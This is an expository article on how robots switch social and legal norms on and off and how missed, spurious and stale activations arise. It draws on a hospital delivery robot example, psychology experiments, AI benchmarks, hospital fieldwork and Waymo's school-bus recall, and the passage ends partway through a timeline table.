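# Missed, spurious and stale norm activations as sources of robot misbehavior

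## How a robot switches norms on and off

Robots that work among people have to follow social and legal norms, most of which apply only in some places and at some times. A designer therefore gives the robot a store of norms and a way to switch on the right ones at the right moment. Switching on a norm, so that it influences what the robot plans and does, is called *activation*. If activation goes wrong, a robot can misbehave even with every relevant norm in its store. Researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology have modelled activation in several ways, and the models differ in ways that determine which errors a robot is prone to.

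A delivery robot carries medication along a hospital corridor at two in the morning and then into a patient's room. In the corridor, it must sound a soft chime while it moves so that nobody steps into its path. This is a *prescription*, a norm that requires an action. In the room, it must not make avoidable noise while the patient sleeps. This is a *prohibition*, a norm that forbids an action. The *setting* is the combination of place, time, event, people and roles that determines which norms apply. Researchers mostly call this "context". *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), for example, describes context as shaping how people interpret signals and how they expect others, including robots, to act.

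The door between a corridor and a room has its own norms. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports what residents and other groups said they want from such robots. Some residents were content for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission first. The right way for a robot to enter a room therefore depends partly on who is inside.

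The robot's *setting detector* uses sensors and stored knowledge to infer which setting the robot is in. The quiet norm has an *activation condition*, the facts that should switch it on (the robot is in a patient's room and someone there is asleep), and a *deactivation condition*, the facts that should switch it off (the patient wakes, or the robot leaves). A *missed activation* occurs if the norm applies and is in the robot's store but does not switch on. If the norm switches on in an empty room, the activation is *spurious*. If it switches on correctly but stays on after the robot returns to the corridor, the activation is *stale*, and the robot may come up silently behind a nurse carrying a tray. Some settings are harder to detect. A patient's room is a *blended setting* because it is both a bedroom and a nurse's workplace, and the norms of both apply at the same time. In an *ambiguous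 setting*, the robot cannot tell which of several possible settings it is in, as when a drawn curtain may hide either someone sleeping or a medical examination.

### What counts as a norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as "an instruction to (not) perform action A in context C", provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and enough demand that others follow it too. This demand separates norms from habits. Many people put milk in their coffee without requiring others to do so, but they do expect others to queue for coffee. Demand varies in strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". On the ward, quiet at night is a norm because nurses keep their voices down and object when a colleague is loud, whether or not the robot's software contains the rule.

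This definition includes the setting because norms differ so much between settings. In early research, Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they named belonged to only one scene. A robot that kept all its norms active all the time would apply the wrong ones almost everywhere.

### The record of a norm

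Software needs the norm in a form that a planner can use. Krishnamoorthy (2019), in *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, writes a norm as eight items, ⟨ν, Σ, φₙ, φₐ, φ_d, σ, δ, π⟩. Filled in for the hospital robot, they might read like this:

| Item | Meaning | The quiet norm |
|---|---|---|
| ν | Type: obligation, permission or prohibition | Prohibition |
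| Σ | States of the world where the norm applies | The robot is in a patient's room |
| φₙ | Which of those states it commands, permits or forbids | The robot is making avoidable noise |
| φₐ | Activation condition | Someone in the room is asleep |
| φ_d | Deactivation condition | Nobody there is asleep, or the robot has left |
| σ | Penalty: a cost, plus any limit on later actions | A cost for each noise; loss of night duty |
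| δ | Authority that issued the norm | The hospital |
| π | Priority, a positive whole number | Below the fire rules |

*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) separates a norm's activation grounds, the situations in which it is active, from its application grounds, the behaviors it covers. The record holds both. A ban on yelling in the library is active for anyone in the library, whatever they are wearing, and it covers yelling loudly as well as plain yelling. A robot can activate a norm correctly but misjudge which behaviors it covers. For example, its norm to be quiet may be active while its software fails to class the whine of its own lift motor as noise.

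Some designers use a shorter record. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) represent a norm with only a context, a behavior and an evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible). A norm is active whenever the facts of the situation logically entail its context. The record has no separate deactivation condition, which matters for stale norms.

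### From activation to expiry

While the robot is in the corridor, the quiet norm sits in the store, switched off. The robot crosses the threshold, the detector reports a patient's room with someone asleep, the activation condition fits the current state, and the norm's status changes to activated. Only now does it touch the robot's plans. Krishnamoorthy plans with a Markov decision process, a model that scores each action by the rewards it can expect from the states that follow. The reward for a step is

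R = R₀ + B,

where R₀ is what the step earns toward the task and B is the sum of penalties, all negative, from the norms that are active. The robot looks up a ready-made plan for exactly that set of active norms, and a norm that is off leaves no trace in the plan.

A robot switches norms on and off so that it can plan faster. In Krishnamoorthy's tests, the time needed to plan with every norm at once grew exponentially with the number of norms. Malle and colleagues see the same danger in comparing every possible action with every norm. Switching norms on and off makes planning feasible, but the switching can fail.

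In the room, the chime now contradicts an active norm. Krishnamoorthy's example of such a conflict is a robot about to enter a bedroom while a bedroom-privacy norm is active. If the hospital robot chimes anyway, the norm's status changes to violated. When the robot leaves the room, the norm is deactivated, or expired, but its record stays in the store for the next room. The norm becomes obsolete only if the hospital withdraws the rule.

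Krishnamoorthy's norm record has a slot for a deactivation condition, but the working system fills it with the negation of the activation condition and checks it again at every time step. In this system, and in that of Olson and colleagues, a norm can outlast its setting only if the robot's information is out of date, which helps prevent stale activation.

Some norms cannot be tracked from the present situation alone. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) uses the example of a car that enters Milan's limited-traffic area during certain hours. Its driver must then pay by a deadline that runs from the moment of entry. The duty continues after the car leaves the area, so the car's current location does not show whether payment is due. Similarly, a hospital robot cannot tell from its current surroundings alone that a nurse has told it to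 wait outside until she calls. For norms like these, a robot must remember the event that started them and detect the event that ends them, which it can miss. It must also track each activation separately. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) treats every activation of a norm as a new instance with its own deadline. A robot that must report each delivery has three reports to send after delivering to three rooms, and sending one should not cancel the other two.

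### Two ways to bring a norm on

Malle and colleagues describe two ways for a robot to use what it senses to determine which norms to follow. It can recognize the whole setting, collecting features until "patient's room at night" is the most likely description and then loading all the norms stored under that name. Or it can let single features activate their own norms, without ever deciding what kind of place it is in. A sleeping person activates the norm of being quiet, and a closed curtain activates the norm of not looking behind it. This works as long as the right features occur together. Psychologists have run experiments on how settings bring norms to mind, but it is still an open question which method people use.

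In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), the humanoid robot Pepper activated norms by recognizing the whole setting. It learned separate norms for each category of scene and stored each norm with an interval expressing its uncertainty. When the robot labels the scene correctly, it gets even the norms that nothing in view would suggest, such as keeping a diagnosis private. But a wrong label replaces the entire set. A robot that relies on single features loses less when it misses one. If it overlooks the curtain, it loses the curtain norm and keeps the rest. It is also easier to fool, though, because a training mannequin under a blanket looks much like a sleeping person.

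Some designs combine the two approaches. Krishnamoorthy arranges features in a decision tree, a chain of questions in which each answer selects the next question. In a tree built from people's judgments about household scenes, the most informative question was about danger, followed by the robot's goal where danger was low or absent. If the robot cannot see everything or has no time to continue, the tree can return a provisional set of norms partway down. The tree predicts a priority for each kind of norm, and the norm counts as active if its priority exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces spurious activations but causes more missed ones. Malle and colleagues suggest letting the two approaches check each other, so that a few norms activated by obvious features narrow down the setting, and the robot then uses the likely setting to decide what else to look for.

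### The errors, sorted

Asking whether the norm applies and whether it is on is enough to sort most cases. Telling a spurious norm from a stale one also requires knowing whether the norm applied earlier.

| Does the norm apply now? | Is it on? | Did it apply when it came on? | Result | The hospital robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | – | Correct | Silent beside a sleeper |
| Yes | No | – | Missed activation | Chimes beside a sleeper |
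| No | No | – | Correct | Chimes in the corridor |
| No | Yes | No | Spurious activation | Silent in an empty room, for a mannequin |
| No | Yes | Yes | Stale activation | Still silent after returning to the corridor |

Whether a norm applies depends on the facts, regardless of what the robot's sensors report or what condition a programmer wrote. If the programmer wrote "in a patient's room" but forgot "someone is asleep", the software will run exactly as written and still turn on the quiet norm spuriously every afternoon while patients are awake. A norm that turns off too early counts as missed, because it still applies but is not on.

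The table treats each norm separately, but a change of setting usually affects several. Suppose the detector keeps outputting "corridor" for ten seconds after the robot enters the room. The chime norm is then stale and the quiet norm is missed. These count as two errors, although the patient hears only one chime and an engineer would find only one fault. With whole-setting recognition, the two errors nearly always occur together because a single label controls both norms.

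When single features switch norms on and off, two norms that should change together may not. Suppose the camera detects a sleeping person and activates the quiet norm, but the chime norm stays active because the door sensor never sends the signal that would deactivate it. The two norms now conflict. Krishnamoorthy's system resolves such conflicts by priority, so if the quiet norm ranks higher, the robot stays silent and nobody notices that the chime norm is stale. The error will show up later, when the robot chimes in a room where no active norm outranks the chime norm.

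### Failures that look the same from outside

A robot that chimes beside a sleeping patient may have no quiet norm in its store, rather than one it failed to activate. Supplying the rule fixes that problem, and current models follow supplied rules well. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LUDIUS*, had AI models control a simulated household robot under one family's stated customs for the Korean New Year, then reversed some of the customs, for example by having children served before elders. Of 57 cases that models had passed under the original rules, they passed 56 under the reversed ones.

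It is harder to tell whether a robot doesn't know a norm or failed to activate it when nobody can inspect its stored norms, as with a large AI model. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on ordinary errands in 550 simulated scenes, each with an unstated norm. The models complied in 24.7% of trials with no hint, in 43.9% after a broad reminder such as "follow traffic rules", and in 63.8% when the prompt stated the rule. On errands that involved someone's private bedroom, compliance rose from 0.7% to 71.3%. Stating a rule both teaches it and brings it to mind, so these gains alone don't show whether the models didn't know the norms or failed to activate them.

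A further test by Zhao and colleagues gives better evidence. When they described the relevant parts of the scene to one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, its compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%. For most of the errands the description contained no norm, so the model must already have had it. The bedroom description was an exception, because it told the model to consider whether it should enter. Missed activation therefore looks like the better explanation for much of the shortfall.

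A robot can also deliberately break a norm that is switched on. In an example with made-up numbers for Krishnamoorthy's formula, a fast entry with the chime scores 10, a slow and silent one scores 8, and breaking the quiet norm subtracts 5. With the norm on, the fast entry scores only 5, so the robot goes in silently. If the robot misses the norm, the fast entry keeps its 10 and the robot chimes. If the drug is urgent and a slow entry scores only 3, the robot chimes even with the norm on, by 5 to 3. The chime wakes the patient whether the norm is missed or deliberately broken, but the planner counts the penalty only when the norm is on.

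Sometimes both norms are on and the robot ranks them badly. Even a correct ranking can look like a failure to an observer. In a simulated kitchen, Krishnamoorthy's robot sees a fire on the stove and a child walking toward it. It leads the child away before returning to the fire. An observer might think it ignored the fire, but the fire norm was on and correctly ranked below a more important one. In the system built by Olson and colleagues, a later, broader prohibition can cancel an earlier, narrower duty. A user named Karli says that her health conditions must be shared with her children, and later says, "Do not share my medical records." The system then refuses to tell the children. Karli may have meant that. If she did not, the robot has misjudged which of two active norms prevails, and improving its setting detector would not help.

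Finally, the robot may fail to carry out a norm that is on and correctly ranked. Kim and colleagues score what the robot attempted separately from whether the whole episode succeeded. In the New Year episodes, GPT-4o, an older model, attempted the appropriate thing 56% of the time and succeeded 37% of the time. The much newer GPT-6 Astra attempted it 88% of the time and succeeded 85% of the time. GPT-4o and some of the smaller models often wrote a reply as text but never issued the command that makes the robot speak, so the residents heard nothing.

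## Missed activation: the robot does not notice that a norm applies

Four things must go right, in order, for a robot to activate a norm. The scene must contain a *cue*, a fact that the robot could detect and that shows the norm applies, such as a patient's closed eyes. The robot's sensors must register the cue. Its software must classify the sensor data, so that a patch of pixels becomes "person, asleep". Finally, the robot must link that classification to its stored norm about being quiet. A driverless car depends on the same steps to respond to a speed-limit sign or the flashing lights of a school bus. If any step fails, the robot carries on as though the norm did not apply.

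Even good components miss a norm fairly often when four of them have to work in a row. Suppose each link holds 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones held. The norm then comes on in

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

of the cases where it should. A robot that visits forty sleeping patients in a night would chime beside about seven of them. To reach 95% for the whole chain, each link would have to hold 98.7% of the time. One poor link also caps the total. If the software recognizes only half of the sleepers, the robot activates the norm 43% of the time, and perfecting the other three links would raise that only to 50%.

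A second cue helps if it can fail independently of the first. Two independent chains, each working 81% of the time, would activate the norm in about 96% of cases. Two cues that reach the robot through the same camera are not independent, because a dark room hides both. If either cue alone can activate the norm, the robot will also activate it more often when it does not apply.

The broken link affects what people in the room see:

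| Broken link | What went wrong | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The patient is asleep behind a drawn curtain | Chimes, as it would in an empty room |
| Sensing | The room is too dark for the camera | Chimes, and may also bump the bed |
| Classification | The software labels the sleeper "awake, resting" | Greets the patient aloud |
| Link to the norm | The label is "eyes closed", but the norm's activation condition expects "asleep" | Steers carefully around the bed, chiming |

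The last case is the most confusing to watch because the robot has clearly detected the person. A better camera would not fix this failure, and rewriting the norm would not help when the robot can't see someone in the dark.

Cues are often missing because communities seldom post their norms. Malle and colleagues (2019) point out that few laws appear on public signs, so a robot has to work out most norms from ordinary objects and people. Sensing can also be difficult. *Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart!* (Taylor, Tanjim and colleagues, 2025) describes emergency rooms where alarms and conversation drown out other sounds and crowded equipment blocks the view. People steered the robotic supply carts by remote control, so the paper describes the difficulty but doesn't record a robot failing.

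AI models make classification errors in tests. In *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models what the person wearing a camera should do next. In one clip, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook the scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to support the lift. Given a written description of another clip, o3-mini classified housework as entertainment and missed that the women in the scene needed help. A norm of helping applied, but the model didn't act on it because it had mislabeled the activity.

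### How a scene brings norms to mind in people

People make the last link quickly and without apparent effort, and psychologists have tried to find out how. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on which norms a scene brings to mind and how fast.

Study 1 analyzed answers from 119 people recruited online. Each saw photographs of four of eight public places: a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public restroom, a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library. A short sentence first gave them a role, such as farm worker. Participants were asked either what they were supposed to do there, what they were allowed to do, or what they were not allowed to do, and each person got the same question for all four pictures. They had a minute per picture to type as many answers as they could.

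People named fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene (4.95 against 6.37) and agreed on them less. On average, 37% of participants named any given prescription in a scene's top ten, compared with 27% for prohibitions. The larger difference was in how specific the norms were to their scenes. Of the 80 top prescriptions, ten for each scene, 87.5% appeared for only one scene, compared with 82.5% of the top permissions and 48.8% of the top prohibitions. People who see a library can therefore infer a good deal about what to do there, but rather less about what to avoid.

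The difference held up in a replication with 120 people per type of norm. It also remained when "not allowed" was changed to "forbidden", so it wasn't simply due to people being slow to process a "not". As a control, some participants reported whatever came to mind when they saw the picture. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched any of the ten most common associations. This matters for robots because association alone is a poor way to identify a scene's norms. The researchers note that tables and chairs are closely associated in memory, but people are expected to eat at tables and sit on chairs.

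Study 2 measured how quickly people responded. After exclusions, 322 people saw the same scenes, each with a list of 14 actions. Seven were actions that Study 1 participants had often named for that scene, and seven came from the lists for other scenes. For each action, participants pressed a key to answer yes or no to a question such as "Are you supposed to do this here?" If the picture had already brought a norm to mind, participants should say yes to that norm faster.

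| Type of norm | "Yes" to the scene's own | "Yes" to imported ones | Time for own | Time for imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | 95% | 51% | 1087 ms | 1330 ms |
| Permission | 98% | 65% | 1095 ms | 1318 ms |
| Prohibition | 83% | 68% | 1522 ms | 1374 ms |

People recognized a scene's own prescriptions about a quarter of a second faster than those imported from other scenes. But they recognized the scene's own prohibitions more slowly than imported ones, and Malle and colleagues have no ready explanation for this reversal. In a follow-up with new scenes that was still running, people recognized both kinds of prohibitions equally slowly. The reversal may therefore be a fluke, but the lack of an advantage for a scene's own prohibitions probably is not.

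In their interpretation, people recall what a scene prescribes as soon as they encounter it, but recall a prohibition only when somebody proposes the prohibited action. This would be efficient, because a visitor arriving at a beach gains nothing by recalling that murder is prohibited there, as it is on every beach. Nudity is allowed on some beaches, so the others need a specific ban on it.

The researchers also calculated how well people told a scene's own norms from imported ones. The usual measure is

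d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of yes answers to the scene's own norms, F is the share of yes answers to imported ones, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of zero means that people cannot tell the two apart. The average was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions.

The second score is harder to interpret than the first. The formula counts every yes to a norm imported from another scene as a mistake, but a smoking ban that people named for a library may well hold in a boardroom too. Malle and colleagues reply that participants were less ready to say yes to prohibitions in general, so they were not simply accepting them all. This answers only part of the objection, because a correct yes still lowers the score. The response times are better evidence. If a scene brought its prohibitions to mind, people should have recognized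 them about as fast as prescriptions, but they took over 400 milliseconds longer.

Eight scenes are a small sample, and these are easy to tell apart. Eight different restaurants would be a harder test. The researchers suspect that dangerous places bring more prohibitions to mind, and hospitals have several of those. The experiments do not explain how people recognize a setting.

### Loading norms on entry or checking them on action

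A robot with the same design would load a room's prescriptions when it entered and leave the prohibitions in storage. When planning whether to sound the chime, it would look up whether the setting prohibits sounds.

This division can be justified without relying on psychology. Checking the actions a planner proposes can catch a forbidden action, but not an omission. If the planner does not propose knocking, checking its proposals will not activate the norm that requires it. The setting has to activate prescriptions, because nothing else will add the required action to the planner's list.

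Either half can still miss norms. Loading norms on entry fails if the setting changes while the robot is inside, as when a patient dozes off during a delivery, so the robot has to reload them whenever the relevant facts change. Checking norms on action fails for things the robot does without deciding to, such as letting its motor whine. It also depends on the first three links of the chain. For example, to find out whether a chime is forbidden, the robot must know that someone is asleep.

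The other difficulty is the amount of checking, which is why robots switch norms on and off at all. A planner that has ten actions and looks five steps ahead has 10⁵, or 100,000, possible sequences. Checking each of the five steps in each sequence against 200 prohibitions takes 100 million comparisons. Checking only the sequence that the planner prefers takes 1,000, although the robot has to plan again each time a prohibition blocks a step. Sorting the prohibitions by type of action cuts the number further, since a chime needs checking only against the rules about sound. But if a programmer has filed the chime under "safety signals", the robot will never check it against the quiet norm.

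To limit the checking, Malle and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the robot be guided mostly by the setting's prescriptions. There are few of them, and the right ones are safe to pursue. Before taking up a goal, the robot compares it with that short list and, if it finds no match, asks a person whether the goal is part of its duties. This would prevent many missed prohibitions, but the robot would ask many questions, which staff on a busy ward may not welcome.

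It is unclear how much a robot would gain from copying people here. People need over a second to decide whether one action is forbidden, and a computer can go through thousands of rules in that time. If the robot's planner evaluates few actions and its store of rules is small, the robot can check every rule, and there is less reason to load only the prescriptions on entry.

### What current models notice

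In 2019, Malle and colleagues judged that recognizing the relations in a setting, such as who is doing what in which role, was "currently out of reach" for artificial agents. That was fair then but is no longer true. *Vision-language models*, AI models that take in images or video along with text, now recognize much of what goes on between people. *AIRIS* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on first-person video in November 2026, and the best scored 93.6% on identifying the relevant person and what that person was looking at, pointing to or expressing. Models still miss norms, but increasingly at the later links.

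EgoNormia was an early attempt to find out which link fails. Its 1,853 questions come from short first-person clips. For each clip, a model picks the most appropriate of five next actions and then the best justification for it. The strongest model of early 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, against 92.4% for people. These models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the error analysis is of more lasting interest. Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 100 representative tasks and traced over 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and under 25% to perception. Not all of these reasoning errors were missed activations. The test favors scenes in which norms conflict, and some models knew the relevant norms but ranked them badly. Ranking errors made up a larger share of the better models' mistakes.

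In *EgoGapBench* (July 2026), models tended to choose what somebody in the scene was doing over what the camera wearer ought to do. The benchmark reran 543 EgoNormia questions with an extra wrong answer. An action taken from an unrelated video did little harm as the extra answer, but models often chose an action visible in the clip itself. In one comparison, accuracy was 57.5% with the unrelated action and 42.4% with the visible one. In another, it was 62.6% and 32.4%. Which norms apply to a robot depends partly on its role, which its camera does not show. A hospital robot with this weakness might see a nurse pull back a curtain and conclude that it should do the same, although the norm that permits this applies to nurses.

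Models do much better when someone asks them about a norm directly. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) had five models judge how people in stories and pictures kept or broke five norms. GPT-4o, already an old model by then, was right 98.75% of the time on text and 92.5% on images. But a question about a norm reveals that one is at stake, whereas a robot on a ward has to notice without being asked that it is about to break one.

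*NormAct* gives models errands without asking or hinting about the norms that apply. The three models reached the errand's goal in 67.4% of trials, but the most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was to reach it while breaking the unstated norm. In 150 trials for each duty, the models never washed the dishes they had used or returned a shared object, though they completed about 64% of those errands. When the prompt stated the rule, they washed the dishes 42.7% of the time and returned the object 50% of the time. Both duties begin when the errand is otherwise over, which may be why a planner working toward the errand's goal omits them.

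Zhao and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. The models failed to identify the applicable norm in 47.3% of all trials without a hint, but in only 12.5% when the rule was stated. Stating the rule also exposed a planning problem that missed activation had hidden, as the share of trials in which the model served either the goal or the norm at the expense of the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%.

Models may see the objects in a scene well enough but fail to pick out the ones that matter. This would explain why Rezaei and colleagues attribute only a minority of EgoNormia errors to perception, while in NormAct describing the scene in words helped more than anything short of stating the rule. The human-written descriptions in NormAct mentioned only what was relevant to the task, so the model did not have to make that selection itself. *NoRA* (2026), another successor to EgoNormia, tests this step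 more directly by asking models to connect visible facts to reasons and possible next actions.

Giving a model more norms to read is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro plan with five general norms retrieved from a bank of 150,000 entries, and its compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. Rezaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o five worked examples from similar scenes, and its score on their EgoNormia benchmark rose from 39.8% to 49.2%. Randomly chosen examples raised it only to 41.3%, so most of the gain came from the similarity of the scenes. The tasks also differ, since the EgoNormia prompt explicitly requests the appropriate action. Still, a robot seems to gain more from a norm that someone has already matched to a scene like its own than from a longer list of norms.

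A small add-on model can help match norms to situations. Zhao and colleagues trained one, NormPredictor, to look at the scene and the errand and write a short note on what is relevant and which norm might apply. Its notes named the right norm 67.3% of the time, and with them Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rose to 50.2%. That is close to the roughly 47% expected from multiplying NormPredictor's accuracy by Gemini's 70.4% compliance when the prompt stated the correct rule.

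Newer models follow a norm well once they have it. *NormGym* (2026) placed agents among others whose norms they had to infer. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the true norm, it completed its task and kept the norm 90.7% of the time, slightly above the best human result of 88.0%. Inferring the norm was harder, but when an agent fails to do so, the norm is missing from the agent's store, so the failure does not count as a missed activation.

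The AIRIS results show a large gap between noticing and responding correctly. The test reveals each video only up to the moment of the question, as a robot would experience it. To react correctly, a model had to decide whether to step in, what kind of action to take, which specific action to take and, if it spoke, what kind of remark to make. None of the 45 models got all of this right even 15% of the time. The figure is low partly because the decisions are scored together, since four independent decisions that are each right 62% of the time would give about the same result. A wrong reaction also does not necessarily break a norm. The models also responded too early. When the video did not yet show what a person wanted and the right answer was to wait, they guessed in 26% to 51% of cases, depending on the model family. Making a robot quicker to respond would therefore reduce missed norms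 but risk activating the wrong ones.

### Delivery robots on hospital wards

Fieldwork in hospitals shows how people react when a robot takes no account of the setting, though it seldom reveals which step failed. In the best-known example, *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) studied how one hospital's staff worked with a TUG, an autonomous delivery robot that looks like a box on wheels and finds its own way through corridors and elevators. According to the blog post *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, one worker in the postnatal ward called the robot "my buddy", while staff in oncology found it extremely annoying.

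*A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010) describes a linen robot that behaved the same way in an oncology unit and a postnatal unit, but suited only the postnatal unit. The robot kept to fixed hours and needed someone to load it, whether or not anyone was free. Oncology staff dealt with critical situations and often had to drop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating room. The postnatal unit had fewer emergencies, and a member of the maintenance staff was always there to load the linen.

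A person making deliveries in oncology would see the rush and wait, or leave the linen and go. The TUG could not tell whether it had come at a good time. This probably isn't missed activation in the strict sense, because a robot that runs on a timetable may have no norm about interruptions to activate. *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* describes hospital delivery robots of that generation as navigating reliably from point to point but having no understanding of patients' status and needs. Such robots had no mechanism for activating such a norm, and the staff of the busier ward had to deal with the interruptions.

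At a Danish hospital, the staff and the robots' developers tried to supply the cues themselves by marking special robot lanes at the hallway junctions. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) draws on time spent in the hospital's basement, where mobile robots towed heavy carts for the kitchen, and on interviews with 26 employees. The narrow hallways had one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for the porters' trucks. Nobody had formally assigned the robots to either lane, and the staff were unsure where the robots belonged. At the junctions, the hospital expected the robots to keep to the lanes marked for them.

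The robots often drove slowly down the middle of the hallway, so workers could not get past, and they stopped whenever a person or object came too close. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup attribute the wandering partly to obstacle avoidance, because the robots had to steer around trucks, people and boxes left on the floor. A robot that leaves its lane to avoid a cyclist has not missed a norm, because it is putting a more important rule first. Driving in the middle and holding up the people behind looks more like a missed norm, but the robot could equally have had no norm about letting others pass. The staff could not tell which explanation was right by watching the robots. Eight of the 16 kitchen workers interviewed did jobs themselves that the robots should have done. Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them.

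The uncertainty about who should give way also arises outside Denmark. Tampere University's *Navigating future hospital logistics* describes a pilot at a Finnish hospital where users wanted the robot to announce when it had priority in a corridor.

Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* describes a more recent case involving Moxi, a 300-pound, one-armed delivery robot used in hospitals near Seattle. A nurse recalled that at Tacoma General, Moxi followed a colleague into an elevator and wedged her into a corner. She could not get out until the robot reached its floor, and then had to ride back down. People sharing an elevator normally leave each other a way out, so this is a plausible case of a missed norm. However, the account is a single anonymous nurse's recollection of what happened to someone else, and a robot that misjudged the space would have done the same thing.

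Most of the nurses' other complaints concern navigation. Moxi got lost in corridors, could not work out which elevator to take, and spun in circles when something blocked its charging spot. These are task failures, which a robot could have even if its norm activation were flawless. Two of the hospitals stopped using Moxi, one in July 2024 and the other in August 2025. Its maker, Diligent Robotics, told Proof News that these early deployments had helped it improve how the robots use elevators, and that its robots have completed more than 1.3 million tasks across the country.

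Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics at the University of Pennsylvania, told Proof News that a nurse walking down a hallway may see a patient struggling, hear someone gasp or notice a dangerous reading on a monitor, and that robots cannot make such observations. Each of these cues gives the nurse a duty to go in and help. A delivery robot that rolls past the same door will finish its errand on time, and its task log will record no error.

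## Spurious activation: a norm comes on where it does not belong

A norm can also come on when it should stay off. The hospital robot that falls silent for a training mannequin makes this error, and the worst likely result is that somebody nearby does not hear it coming. The result can be much worse if the misplaced norm requires a machine to move. In the two cases with the best official records, driverless cars correctly stopped or slowed down, but their software then sent them forward again.

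### A false cue or a condition that is too broad

Some spurious activations start with a false cue, as when the robot's software labels a mannequin "person, asleep". In others, the cue is true but the norm's activation condition is too broad. For example, a programmer might write a norm for keeping quiet and forget to require that someone be asleep.

An engineer can tell a false cue from an overly broad condition by comparing the norm's stored condition with the facts. If the condition did not hold, the cue was false. If it held but the norm still did not apply, the condition was too broad, and a better camera would not fix the error.

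Designers write broad conditions partly because exact ones are hard to write. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes common-sense safety rules as highly dependent on context and infeasible to list in full. The rule "Stop if there is a knife near a person" is easy to write, but it covers many harmless cases along with the dangerous ones.

AI models can behave as if they follow a rule that nobody programmed into them. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, asked ten models whether a robot arm's next movement, lasting about a second, would cause a hazard. The models received camera images, the arm's position and its upcoming commands. In 21 of the 300 questions, the arm was about to make the same cut in a vegetable beside a person, whose hand was on the cutting board in seven questions and away from it in 14. Eight models flagged all seven dangerous cuts, but seven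 of those eight also flagged at least 86% of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged every safe cut.

Shan and colleagues conclude that these seven models responded to the knife rather than to the position of the hand. The images were small, so a model might also have flagged a cut because it could not make out the hand. But Gemini 4 Argon, given the same images, flagged all the dangerous cuts and only two of the 14 safe ones. The images therefore contained enough information to tell the cuts apart, although some models may have been unable to extract it.

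The researchers also gave three of the models a predicted image of how each movement would end. This reduced false alarms about letting go of objects from 49% to 38% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 55% to 43% for GPT-6 Astra. Letting go of an object is a real cue that it may fall, but it is dangerous only if nothing is under the object. The predicted image helped the models check whether anything was there.

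### How a spurious norm overrides a correct one

A spurious norm can do harm even if every other norm is working properly. Imagine that the hospital robot is beside a sleeping patient when a fire alarm rings in a television drama. The robot's fire norm, which requires it to sound a siren, comes on spuriously. With made-up penalties of 5 for breaking the quiet norm and 50 for breaking the fire norm, the planner compares these scores:

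| Norms that are on | Score for silence | Score for the siren | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0 | −5 | Stays silent |
| Quiet and fire | −50 | −5 | Sounds the siren |

The quiet norm is on throughout, and the planner counts its penalty, but the robot still wakes the patient. Anyone watching would probably conclude that the robot had missed the quiet norm. The fire norm is also correctly ranked above the quiet norm, because a siren should wake people in a real fire. If a designer lowered the fire norm's penalty to protect sleepers from false alarms triggered by television dramas, the robot would stay silent in a real fire.

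Emergency norms are especially likely to cause this problem. Designers rank them above almost all other norms, so they usually take precedence in a conflict. They also rarely apply, so a robot has many more chances to activate them wrongly than correctly.

### Waymo's cars and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has swung out its stop arm. In December 2025 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled the software in 3,067 cars because some of them had stopped or started to stop for a school bus, then driven on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

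Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars had features to keep them from impeding "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes determined that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

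In the terms used here, the norm of staying stopped for the school bus was correctly active, but a false cue activated the norm of not impeding priority vehicles, which took precedence. This is an interpretation, as is the similar reading of the Cruise collision below. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA describes what happened as an error of norm activation, and the cars' software may not store separate norms at all.

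| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
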